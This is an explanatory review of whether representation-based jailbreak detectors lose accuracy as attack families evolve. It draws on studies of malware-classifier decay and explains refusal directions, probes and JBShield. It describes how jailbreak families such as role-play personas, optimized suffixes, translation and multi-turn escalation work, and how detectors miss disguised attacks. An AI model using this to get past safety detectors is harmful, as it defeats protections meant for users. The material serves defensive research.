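# Do representation-based jailbreak defenses decay as attack styles evolve?

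## What jailbreaks, activations and concept drift are

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Some defenses look for jailbreaks by reading the numbers that the model computes while it processes a prompt and comparing them with a pattern taken from earlier attacks.

Suppose an engineer builds one of these detectors in the spring of 2023, when the typical jailbreak asks the model to play a character who follows no rules. The engineer gathers a few hundred role-play prompts and a few hundred ordinary ones, fits the detector to the difference, and sets the score at which it raises an alarm. That summer, researchers publish an algorithm that finds near-gibberish strings that make the model comply when added to a request. In the autumn, others show that translating a request into Zulu can also make the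 model comply. In 2024, new attacks are spread over a whole conversation, so that no single message looks harmful. The unchanged detector may miss these newer jailbreaks, just as malware classifiers lose accuracy when new families of malware appear. But a harmful request is still harmful in Zulu, and if the model represents that harm whatever the wording, the detector could keep working.

### Jailbreaks and attack families

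*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and elicit outputs the system would normally refuse to provide. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study built on dated prompts from real users, splits the prompt into an exploit $e$, the text that fools the model, and a payload $p$, the harmful instruction or question. The full prompt is the two joined, $x = e \,\|\, p$.

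The same exploit can be used with many payloads, and vice versa. Maple and colleagues therefore use one set of categories for the harm an attacker wants and another for the mechanism of the attack. Thinking of a jailbreak as an exploit joined to a payload works well for role-play and added suffixes, but badly for translation, where the attacker transforms the payload instead of adding to it.

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one technique. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists 32 attack papers with dates from November 2022 to November 2024. With the early role-play prompts and the multi-turn attacks added, the main families appeared in roughly this order:

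- Instruction override (November 2022): the prompt tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions.
- Role-play (early 2023): the prompt gives the model a persona, such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), that ignores safety rules.
- Optimized suffixes (July 2023): an algorithm such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches, token by token, for a string that makes refusal less likely.
- Ciphers (August 2023): the attacker writes the request in a code that the model can decode.
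- Translation (October 2023): the attacker uses a language that safety training covered thinly.
- Attacker-model refinement (October 2023): a second language model rewrites the request until the target answers.
- Persuasion (January 2024): the prompt argues for an answer, as one person might work on another.
- Decomposition and code (February and March 2024): the attacker breaks the request into innocent-looking pieces or buries it in a programming task.
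- Multi-turn escalation (2024): the attacker opens with a harmless topic and steers the conversation step by step.

These are mostly publication dates, and attacks can be in use before they are published. Role-play prompts in particular came from ordinary users. *Do Anything Now* (2023) identifies 131 jailbreak communities among 1,405 prompts from public platforms, and finds 28 accounts that kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Multi-turn attacks are a separate problem for any detector that scores one message at a time, because each turn appears harmless in isolation, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) points out.

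Old attack families persist alongside new ones. When Maple and colleagues tested eight models with public weights in 2026, role-play and template attacks were still among the most effective. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards; 19 rely on ciphers, and the other nine on techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and suffixes. The 2023 detector therefore faces a growing mix of attacks, and its average detection rate can stay high while it misses nearly all of one new family.

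It is debatable how new a "new" family of jailbreaks is. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most novel jailbreaks recombine tactics from earlier ones. The team used language models to extract 16,901 tactics from 32 attack papers and compressed them into a dictionary of about 397. According to the project page, a dictionary built from attacks before 15 August 2024 could reconstruct the tactics of later attacks from about five to seven entries each. This is decent evidence that attackers reuse ideas, but it is less informative about detectors that read a model's activations, because two familiar tactics in a new combination may still produce activations unlike those of either tactic alone.

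### Activations and projection

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of the token at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The vector begins as a fixed code for the token. Each layer then adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and the output of a small neural network that works on each position separately.

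A 50-token prompt yields about 6.6 million numbers in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. No detector needs all of them, and many use only the last token, whose vector can contain information from the whole prompt.

A detector can turn a vector into a score by projecting it onto a direction, which is a vector $w$ of length one. The projection of $x$ onto $w$ is $s = x \cdot w$, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Suppose a toy model's activations have only two coordinates, with a mean of (5, 4) for harmful prompts and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction from harmless to harmful, $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 and the harmless mean to 1.2. The midpoint between these scores is 3.7.

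A role-play jailbreak produces the activation (4, 3), which projects to 4.8, on the harmful side. An activation at (8, 0) would also project to 4.8, although it is five units away from (4, 3), because projection keeps only the position along $w$. The attacker then puts the same payload into a different exploit, which produces the activation (2, 1). This projects to 2.0, so by this measure the prompt looks harmless, although the attacker's goal has not changed.

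Which tokens a detector uses also matters. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed two harmfulness directions at the same layer, one from the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens and one from the last token alone. The directions were 73 degrees apart; at 90 degrees, they would have had nothing in common.

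### Concept drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the data a classifier receives that makes what it learned fit that data less well. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $y$: $P_t(X, y) \neq P_{t+1}(X, y)$. The definition covers three kinds of change.

The inputs can change while the correct label for each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. This happens, for example, when a detector trained only on English prompts starts receiving prompts in Zulu.

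The mix of classes may change, which is known as prior-probability shift. Attacks then look the same as before but make up a larger or smaller share of the traffic.

The correct label for a given input may also change, so that $P(y \mid X)$ is different. Some statisticians use "concept drift" only for this kind. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains that security researchers usually apply the term to all three kinds because in practice it is very hard to tell how much of a classifier's error each kind has caused.

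New jailbreaks produce the first two kinds. An unfamiliar exploit changes the inputs, and a jailbreak that spreads through a forum changes the share of prompts that are attacks. Piet and colleagues assume that the third kind does not occur, so a prompt that counts as malicious today would have counted as malicious last year. That assumption is right for the text of a prompt, unless the provider changes its policy on what the model should refuse.

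However, a detector that reads activations does not receive the text itself. In the toy model, suppose that only harmless prompts landed near (2, 1) during 2023, and that a new family of jailbreaks now lands there too. Each prompt keeps its label, but the correct label for that point is now uncertain. Barbero and colleagues describe the same problem in malware, where a new family may be indistinguishable from benign programs in the features that the classifier uses. Whether a new jailbreak causes the third kind of drift therefore depends on the representation as much as on the attack. More training examples can teach the detector where the new attacks lie if only the inputs have moved, but if attacks and harmless prompts now share the same points, the detector needs a different input.

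### Detection rate, false positive rate, threshold and AUROC

A detector gives every prompt a score, such as the projection above, and flags prompts that score above a threshold. Its detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts it flags.

Engineers usually decide first how many false alarms they can bear. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this budget as $\alpha$ and set the threshold at the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores on a set of benign prompts. With a budget of 1% and 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold sits where ten of them score higher. Here are the counts for an imaginary detector, with 100 attacks from each of two families:

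| Score | Benign prompts | Role-play attacks | Translated attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the 1% threshold | 10 | 95 | 20 |
| Between the 5% and 1% thresholds | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Below the 5% threshold | 950 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

At the 1% threshold, the detection rate is 95% for role-play and 20% for translation. Pooling the families gives 57.5%, which is far from the rate for either. Lowering the threshold to the 5% mark raises detection of translated attacks to 95% but adds 40 false alarms per thousand benign prompts.

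AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every benign prompt has an AUROC of 1. If scores in the same row of the table count as ties, the AUROC is 0.99 for role-play and 0.95 for translation. The AUROC for translation is high even though the detector misses four in five translated attacks at the 1% threshold, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag too much ordinary traffic to be usable.

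Real detectors show the same gap. Llorente-Saguer tested a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters and measured an AUROC of 0.94 but a detection rate of 30% at 1% FPR.

Detection rate and FPR also don't reflect what share of prompts are attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are role-play attacks. At the 1% threshold, the imaginary detector raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If attacks become ten times rarer, it raises about ten correct alarms and 100 false ones. Both rates are unchanged, but only about one alarm in eleven is now a real attack, down from about one in two.

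### Two rival claims

There are two competing claims about whether a jailbreak detector built in 2023 should still work on later attacks. One is that harmful intent produces a stable pattern in the activations, whatever the wording, so the detector should keep working. The other is that detectors learn little beyond the patterns of the attacks they were trained on, so it should miss more attacks as styles change.

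Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction and their tendency to refuse it along another. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal without reversing the model's representation of the request as harmful. A detector that reads the harmfulness direction could catch those attacks even when the model complies. This is evidence that some jailbreaks leave a stable trace in the model's activations, but the finding does not cover every jailbreak.

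Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Across 12 small models, it reached a mean AUROC of 0.982, with a detection rate of 79.7% at 1% FPR. It also carried over to collections of harmful requests not used in the fitting, and did about as well on copies of the models from which others had removed the ability to refuse.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections.

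The team tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of the test prompts and keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious. After a language model rephrased the harmless questions, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the collections of harmful prompts, and a different test showed that they also reacted to alarming words in innocent questions.

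Part of this conflict may come from the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues kept the boundary that the probe had learned in training. Llorente-Saguer calculated the detection rate from the test data, which amounts to choosing the best threshold after seeing that data. If the scores of unfamiliar harmful requests fall but stay above those of benign prompts, detection collapses under the first method but succeeds under the second. This difference cannot explain the bread experiment, which is direct evidence against those probes. Neither study tests the case of the 2023 detector, because both used plain harmful requests from a new source, with no exploit added.

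The claims predict different results for a family of attacks that the detector wasn't trained on. If the trace is stable, attacks from that family should still score above benign prompts, and a new threshold should recover most of any lost performance. If the detector has learned to recognize only old attacks, the new ones should score like benign prompts. No threshold will then separate the two, and the engineer will need examples of the new family or a different signal. The result may also vary by family. A role-play prompt usually states the harmful request in plain words that the model can recognize, whereas an attack spread over a long conversation may contain no harmful request until the last turns.

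## How malware research measured the decay of classifiers

By 2018, papers on Android malware classifiers were reporting scores as high as 0.99 out of 1, although researchers already knew that classifiers lose accuracy as malware changes. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that flawed tests had inflated the scores. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on twice as many apps over a longer period.

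The score in question, F1, combines precision and recall. Recall is another name for the detection rate. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are malicious. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of malicious programs the classifier flags, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of benign programs it flags. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low.

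### Why random cross-validation flatters a classifier

The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the whole collection, splits it into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

Malware comes in families, groups of closely related programs. Suppose a collection contains 50 variants of a banking trojan that first appeared in 2016. Shuffling the collection and holding out a tenth for testing puts about 45 of them in the training data and five in the test data, so the classifier only has to recognize close relatives of programs it was trained on. A classifier built in 2015 would have been trained on none of the 50. Even for a family of five, the chance that all its members land in the same tenth of the data is about 1 in 10,000. The test therefore contains almost no families that are new to the classifier.

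Cross-validation is a legitimate way to measure how well a classifier would do if future malware resembled past malware, and Pendlebury and colleagues accept it for that purpose. It is a mistake, though, to treat the result as a forecast of how the classifier will actually do.

Existing malware families change too, so classifiers can decay even when no new families appear. In *AndroTruth* (2025), two classifiers that sort malware into families did much worse on later samples than in random five-fold cross-validation, even though every family in the test had also appeared in training. Some of that drop may come from having less training data, since the better classifier's average F1 across families was 0.43 when training data stopped at 2020 and 0.62 when it stopped at 2022.

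### Temporal and spatial bias

Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can misrepresent real use. Temporal bias occurs when the training data include information from after the test samples appeared, or when the benign and malicious samples come from different periods. Spatial bias occurs when malware makes up a larger or smaller share of the test than of the programs the classifier would scan in real use.

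As with the imaginary jailbreak detector, precision depends on how common attacks are, and F1 depends on precision. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 10% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it makes 80 correct detections and 90 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.59. If 900 are malicious, it makes 720 correct detections and 10 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.88 even though the classifier's detection and false alarm rates haven't changed.

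Both biases affected MaMaDroid, a classifier that models which functions in an app call which others. Its developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 when 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues ran it on a collection with 10% malware, its F1 in ten-fold cross-validation was 0.83. When they trained it on older apps and tested it on newer ones, F1 fell to 0.32.

### Three constraints on a fair test

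Both versions of *TESSERACT* divide a dated collection into a training set $Tr$ covering a period of length $W$ and a test set $Ts$ covering a longer period. They split the test period into slots of length $\Delta$, such as a month, and write $time(s)$ for the date of a sample $s$.

Constraint C1 requires every training sample to be strictly older than every test sample:

$$time(s_i) < time(s_j), \quad \forall s_i \in Tr,\ \forall s_j \in Ts$$

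Earlier researchers had already proposed this rule. The other two constraints were new.

Constraint C2 requires benign and malicious samples to come from the same period. For slot number $i$:

$$a_i \le time(s) \le b_i \quad \text{for each sample } s \text{ that falls into slot } i$$

The bounds $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the earliest and latest dates in the slot, so the formula, read literally, is true of any samples. In substance, the rule requires the same bounds for both classes, so a collection with malware from 2013 and benign apps from 2016 breaks it.

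Constraint C3 requires a realistic share of malware in the test:

$$\delta \simeq \hat{\sigma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average share of malware in the test data and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated share in the wild. For Android, a large security company estimated the share in the wild at about 6%, and Google estimated it at 6% to 10% in its 2017 security report. AndroZoo, a public archive of dated apps, contained 16.3% malware in 2023. Kan and colleagues chose 10% and let individual months range from 8% to 12%.

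C3 applies only to the test data. Engineers may still train on a different share of malware, because a classifier trained on a higher share usually catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. They must choose that share without looking at the test labels, as they would have to in real use.

### Area under time

A fair test produces one score for every slot. To compare classifiers with a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time (AUT):

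$$\mathrm{AUT}(P, N) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{P(X_{k+1}) + P(X_k)}{2}$$

$P$ is any performance measure, such as F1 or recall, and $N$ is the number of test slots. $X_k = W + k\Delta$ is the end of the $k$-th slot, and $P(X_k)$ is the performance in that slot. Each term of the sum averages the performance in two neighboring slots, which gives the area of one strip under the performance curve. Dividing by $N-1$, the number of strips, keeps the result between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{AUT}(F_1, 48m)$ is the area under the curve of monthly F1 scores over 48 months.

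If a classifier's F1 scores in three successive months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the strips have areas of 0.7 and 0.5, and AUT is their mean, 0.6. A classifier that scores 0.6 every month has the same AUT. AUT therefore combines how good a classifier is with how fast it decays, and readers need the curve of monthly F1 scores to separate the two.

The values $P(X_k)$ can be point estimates or cumulative estimates. A point estimate uses only the samples in one slot, from $W + (k-1)\Delta$ to $W + k\Delta$. A cumulative estimate uses all samples since testing began, from $W$ to $W + k\Delta$. Suppose 100 malicious apps appear each month, and a classifier catches 90 in the first month, 60 in the second and 30 in the third. The point estimates of its detection rate are 90%, 60% and 30%, and the cumulative estimates are 90%, 75% and 60%. In the third month the classifier misses 70% of new malware,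 but the cumulative estimate is still 60% because it includes the earlier months. Both versions of *TESSERACT* use point estimates by default for this reason.

Point estimates are noisy in time slots with few samples. Pendlebury and colleagues recommend the shortest slot that still holds enough samples, and they aimed for at least 1,000 apps in each.

### Drebin and DeepDrebin over four years

Kan and colleagues applied these rules to two well-known classifiers. Drebin describes an app by a long list of yes-or-no features taken from its files without running it, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. A linear support vector machine gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. This score, $w \cdot x$, is the same kind of projection as in the toy jailbreak detector. DeepDrebin feeds the same features to a neural network.

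The data were 259,230 AndroZoo apps from January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 were malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. The team excluded apps flagged by one to three products. They trained both classifiers on the 2014 apps, using the 10,000 most useful of more than two million features, and tested them without retraining on each month from 2015 to 2018.

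In ten-fold cross-validation, F1 was 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin. In the dated test, their AUT over 48 months was 0.50 and 0.49. The team also computed AUT for shorter windows, which shows when the losses occurred:

| Test year | Classifier | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Whole year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | Drebin | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 2015 | DeepDrebin | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
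| 2016 | Drebin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2016 | DeepDrebin | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | Drebin | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 2017 | DeepDrebin | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | Drebin | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2018 | DeepDrebin | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The decline is uneven. Drebin held steady for nine months, lost a third of its score over the next two quarters, and recovered a little before falling again. Both classifiers improved during most of 2018 and then fell sharply in the last quarter. The dip at the end of 2016 is less reliable than the other results, because AndroZoo had few apps from those months.

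Most of the loss in 2018 came from the age of the training data rather than from malware that was harder for any classifier to detect. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained new classifiers on each year of the same collection. A Drebin trained on 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 on the apps of 2018, about twice the 0.39 of the version trained on 2014. For DeepDrebin, the figures were 0.82 and 0.37.

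#### Missed malware and false alarms

The decay appeared first in recall. Over the first 24 months, Drebin's AUT was 0.85 for precision but only 0.49 for recall. Precision stayed roughly level during those two years while recall fell. The classifier was missing more and more malware without raising many more false alarms, so a security team that judged it by its alarms would have noticed little wrong.

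Precision dropped in the third year. Drebin raised 596 false alarms in the first 24 months and 2,605 in the next 24. The later period contained about 1.8 times as many apps, so the number of false alarms per app more than doubled.

#### The lost lead of deep learning

The 2018 study found deep learning the most durable approach. On 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, AUT over 24 months was 0.64 for the neural network, 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the network might have learned a more lasting representation of the features, while a linear classifier tends to rely on a few that soon become outdated. They did not claim that this holds in general.

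In the extended study, DeepDrebin again led over the first 24 months, by 0.64 to 0.61, mostly because of its results in 2016. Its score then fell more than Drebin's at the start of 2017, and it trailed for most of the remaining two years. Kan and colleagues do not identify the cause. Their result shows that the ranking of two classifiers can depend on when the test ends. Drebin was ahead after nine months, DeepDrebin was ahead after two years, and the two were level after four.

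### When the two classes come from different years

Taking malware and benign apps from different periods, which breaks C2, can teach a classifier to detect an app's age instead of whether it is malicious. Suppose the malware in a training set dates from 2013 and the benign apps from 2016. The benign apps will use Android functions that didn't exist in 2013, so the classifier can separate the classes by looking for those functions. If the test data have the same gap, this shortcut also works on them and inflates the score.

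Pendlebury and colleagues found in 2018 that mismatched periods inflated F1. Drebin scored 0.77 with mismatched periods and 0.58 in the realistic setting, and MaMaDroid scored 0.65 and 0.32. The extended study did not reproduce this inflation. Drebin scored 0.30 with mismatched periods and 0.47 in the realistic setting, and DeepDrebin scored 0.37 and 0.36.

Kan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the shortcut could plausibly raise or lower a classifier's score. If the malware in the test is recent enough to use the newer functions, a classifier that associates those functions with benign apps will miss it. A mismatch in dates therefore makes a score unreliable, but not always too high.

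Other differences in origin have the same effect. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps and malware from different app stores, taking one class from Google Play and the other from smaller markets. F1 was 0.90 when each class in the test set came from the same source as in training, and 0.08 when they swapped the sources. With both classes from Google Play, it was 0.78. The classifier had largely learned which store an app came from, much as the probes Wang and colleagues tested on harmless questions had learned the phrasing of particular prompt collections.

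### What newer data add

Collections that span more years confirm the decay. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four common classifiers on the first two years. The one that did best on fresh data, a decision-tree method called LightGBM, had an F1 of 0.97 on held-out apps from those years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from about 2% to 51% and then 64%, while its false positive rate stayed below 3%. About 37% of the collection is malware, well above the share found in practice, so the F1 scores are probably too high.

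Scores again declined unevenly. They fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, rose for 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found the same irregularity in classifiers trained on data from 2013, some of which did better on the years after 2017 than on 2016 and 2017. The time since training therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a classifier's performance has dropped.

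Changing the detection threshold may recover some of the lost detection without new training data. Haque and colleagues also tested LightGBM on an older collection, using training data from 2012. On apps from 2015 to 2018, it missed 45% of the malware, but its AUROC was still 0.96 and it flagged only 0.6% of benign apps. Most malware still scored higher than most benign apps, so a lower threshold would probably have caught much of what it missed. A new threshold would help less on the newer collection, where LightGBM's AUROC for the latest years was only 0.78, because the scores separated malware from benign apps less well.

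Haque and colleagues attribute the low false positive rate to benign apps changing little over the years. But Kamol and colleagues measured the change in each class and found that benign apps had moved further from their 2013 distribution than malware had, especially in how their functions call one another. The false positive rate could still be low, since a benign app can change a great deal without coming to resemble the malware of 2013.

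Kamol and colleagues also tested whether combining features from an app's files, its behavior when run, and the structure of its function calls holds up better than using one kind of feature alone. On apps from 2018 to 2025, the combination raised LightGBM's F1 from 0.36 to 0.48. This probably overstates the benefit, because they report the best combination method for each test. Agreement between classifiers trained on each kind of feature separately fell from strong in 2014 to worse than chance in 2024.

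#### Windows malware

Decay has been slower in most tests on Windows programs. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of Windows files from 2017 and measured an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. In *AsmRAG* (2026), F1 for a classifier built on a standard set of Windows features fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 across test files from June 2023 to December 2024. F1 for a system that retrieves known malware with similar machine code fell from 0.968 to 0.951. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because the operating system also changes more slowly.

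A short test period can also hide a classifier's failure on new malware families. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) has 3.2 million files, split into 52 weeks for training and the following 12 for testing. The test set has 303,000 malicious files, but only 2,709 come from the 75 sizable families that are absent from training. Missing all 2,709 would lower a classifier's overall detection rate by less than one percentage point.

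*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware classifiers on files collected five years after the training data. Most deep networks did well only right after deployment, while classifiers built on expert-designed features held up better. The choice of features may matter more than the choice of learning algorithm. Many of the networks in *EXE-Bench* read raw bytes, whereas DeepDrebin uses the same expert-designed features as Drebin, which may explain why deep learning seems to have done better in the study by Kan and colleagues.

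#### Revisions to the method

Later work has also found problems with *TESSERACT*'s own procedure. A single split into training and test years can favor one classifier by chance, which Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. They trained classifiers on one year and tested them on the next. For the test years 2015 to 2018, Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, and DeepDrebin's was 0.69, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.82, so DeepDrebin scored higher only in 2018. MalScan, which is based on function calls, never exceeded 0.53 in the first three years but scored higher than both in 2018, at 0.83. Chow and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test over successive periods and reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT, which were 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin and 0.70 and 0.10 for DeepDrebin.

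Another criticism concerns the way AUT averages. It gives every month about the same weight, however few samples the month contains. December 2016 has only 75 samples in the collection that Kan and colleagues used, and leaving that month out raised the average AUT of one classifier from 0.46 to 0.49. Ponte and colleagues instead weight each period by its number of samples:

$$T(f) = \sum_i \frac{|S_i|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\, F1_i(f)$$

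Here $|S_i|$ is the number of samples in period $i$, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the total number, and $F1_i(f)$ is the F1 score of classifier $f$ in that period. If a classifier scores 0.8 on 1,000 files in one period and 0.2 on 50 files in the next, AUT is 0.5 and the weighted score is 0.77. The weighted version is less sensitive to noise, but it can hide a recent collapse if the latest period has little data. Sample counts also often reflect how diligently someone collected files rather than how many were in circulation. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still uses AUT for a test over 12 weekly slots.

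App dates are less certain than C1 assumes. Kan and colleagues dated each app by a field that records when its code was last modified. They compared this field with the date VirusTotal first received the file for 25,000 apps, and the two always matched. Chow and colleagues object that attackers can alter the field and that Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also returns to circulation years later. Chow and colleagues drew samples from 2014 to 2018 from the archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025, and got different mixtures of families for the same years. They recommend using the date an app appeared in a store, since that is when a classifier would have had to classify it.

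Chow and colleagues applied their recommendations to 196,450 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, of which 10% were malware. The average AUT was 0.43 for Drebin and 0.44 for DeepDrebin. In a version with 42% malware, the scores rose to 0.59 and 0.61, so the share of malware still matters as much as C3 implies. Chow and colleagues doubt that 10% is still the right figure, because the share in AndroZoo varies from month to month, but they kept it for lack of a better estimate.

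## How defenses read and use activation directions

Drebin keeps the same feature weights and threshold until someone retrains it. A defense that reads activations likewise applies numbers fixed when it was built to every new prompt. Designs differ in what those numbers are and in whether setting them requires examples of known jailbreaks.

### The refusal direction

The simplest design needs only a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. An engineer runs both through the host model, the model that the defense protects, and collects the activations at one layer $l$ and token position $i$. As in the toy model, subtracting the harmless mean $\nu$ from the harmful mean $\mu$ gives a direction:

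$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Each layer and token position gives a different candidate for the refusal direction. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) follows the procedure of Arditi and colleagues to choose one. The procedure removes each candidate from the activations to see whether the model stops refusing harmful requests, and adds it to see whether the model starts refusing harmless ones. Among the candidates that leave the model's other abilities intact, it selects the one with the largest effect.

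This procedure selects directions by how well they control refusal, not by how well they separate attacks from ordinary prompts. Some of the jailbreaks Zhao and colleagues studied weakened the refusal signal.

For a new prompt with activation $h$, the detector computes either the projection onto $r$ or the cosine similarity with it:

$$\mathrm{proj}_r(h) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|r\|}, \qquad \cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

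Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between $h$ and $r$, not on the length of $h$. In the toy model, the activations (4, 3) and (8, 0) both projected to 4.8, but their cosines are 0.96 and 0.60. The disguised attack at (2, 1) looked harmless by projection, but its cosine of 0.89 is closer to the harmful mean's 0.97 than to the harmless mean's 0.60. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a detector catches an attack, although projection would have worked better with other numbers.

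Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a last-token version of this detector on Llama-3.1-8B in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They set the threshold to flag 10% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for contrast, harmful ones. The detector's AUROC on XSTest was 0.90, but at that threshold it flagged only 13% of plain harmful requests from another collection.

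Engineers can also build a refusal direction from words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable". HiddenDetect does this, then measures the cosine similarity between that direction and the last token's activation at several layers (Derya and Sunar, 2026, *Revisiting JBShield*).

### Linear probes

A linear probe also scores a prompt along a direction, but training chooses the direction. The probe turns an activation $x$ into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

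$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The engineer labels each training prompt with $y = 1$ for harmful or $y = 0$ for harmless. Logistic regression then finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

Logistic regression accounts for how much the prompts vary, which a difference of means does not. In the toy model, the means are 3 apart in the first coordinate and 4 apart in the second, so subtracting them gives the second coordinate more weight. But if prompts of both kinds vary widely along the second coordinate and little along the first, the first separates them better, and logistic regression will give it more weight.

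A linear probe can detect far more harmful requests than a difference of means. With thresholds set by the same rule, Hu and colleagues' probe flagged 93% of the plain harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13% for the difference of means. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 99% and 50%. Some of the gap may exist because the detectors used different activations. A probe will also learn any other difference between its two sets of training prompts, such as the phrasing that caused errors in the probes of Wang and colleagues.

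AlignTree projects the last token's activation at every layer onto a single refusal direction, and also uses nonlinear classifiers, each trained on one layer and one of eight token positions. Goren and colleagues keep only the most accurate classifiers, half as many as the model has layers. A random forest, which takes a vote among 50 small decision trees, combines all the scores into one. They trained the forest partly on jailbreaks from two known families, PAIR and AutoDAN, and chose the threshold with a version of F1 that favors precision, so that the defense would block few harmless prompts.

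### JBShield's two signals

A defense needs to respond differently to jailbreaks than to plain harmful requests, which the model will usually refuse by itself. *JBShield* (2025) therefore uses two directions. The "toxic concept" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" direction separates jailbreaks from undisguised versions of the same requests.

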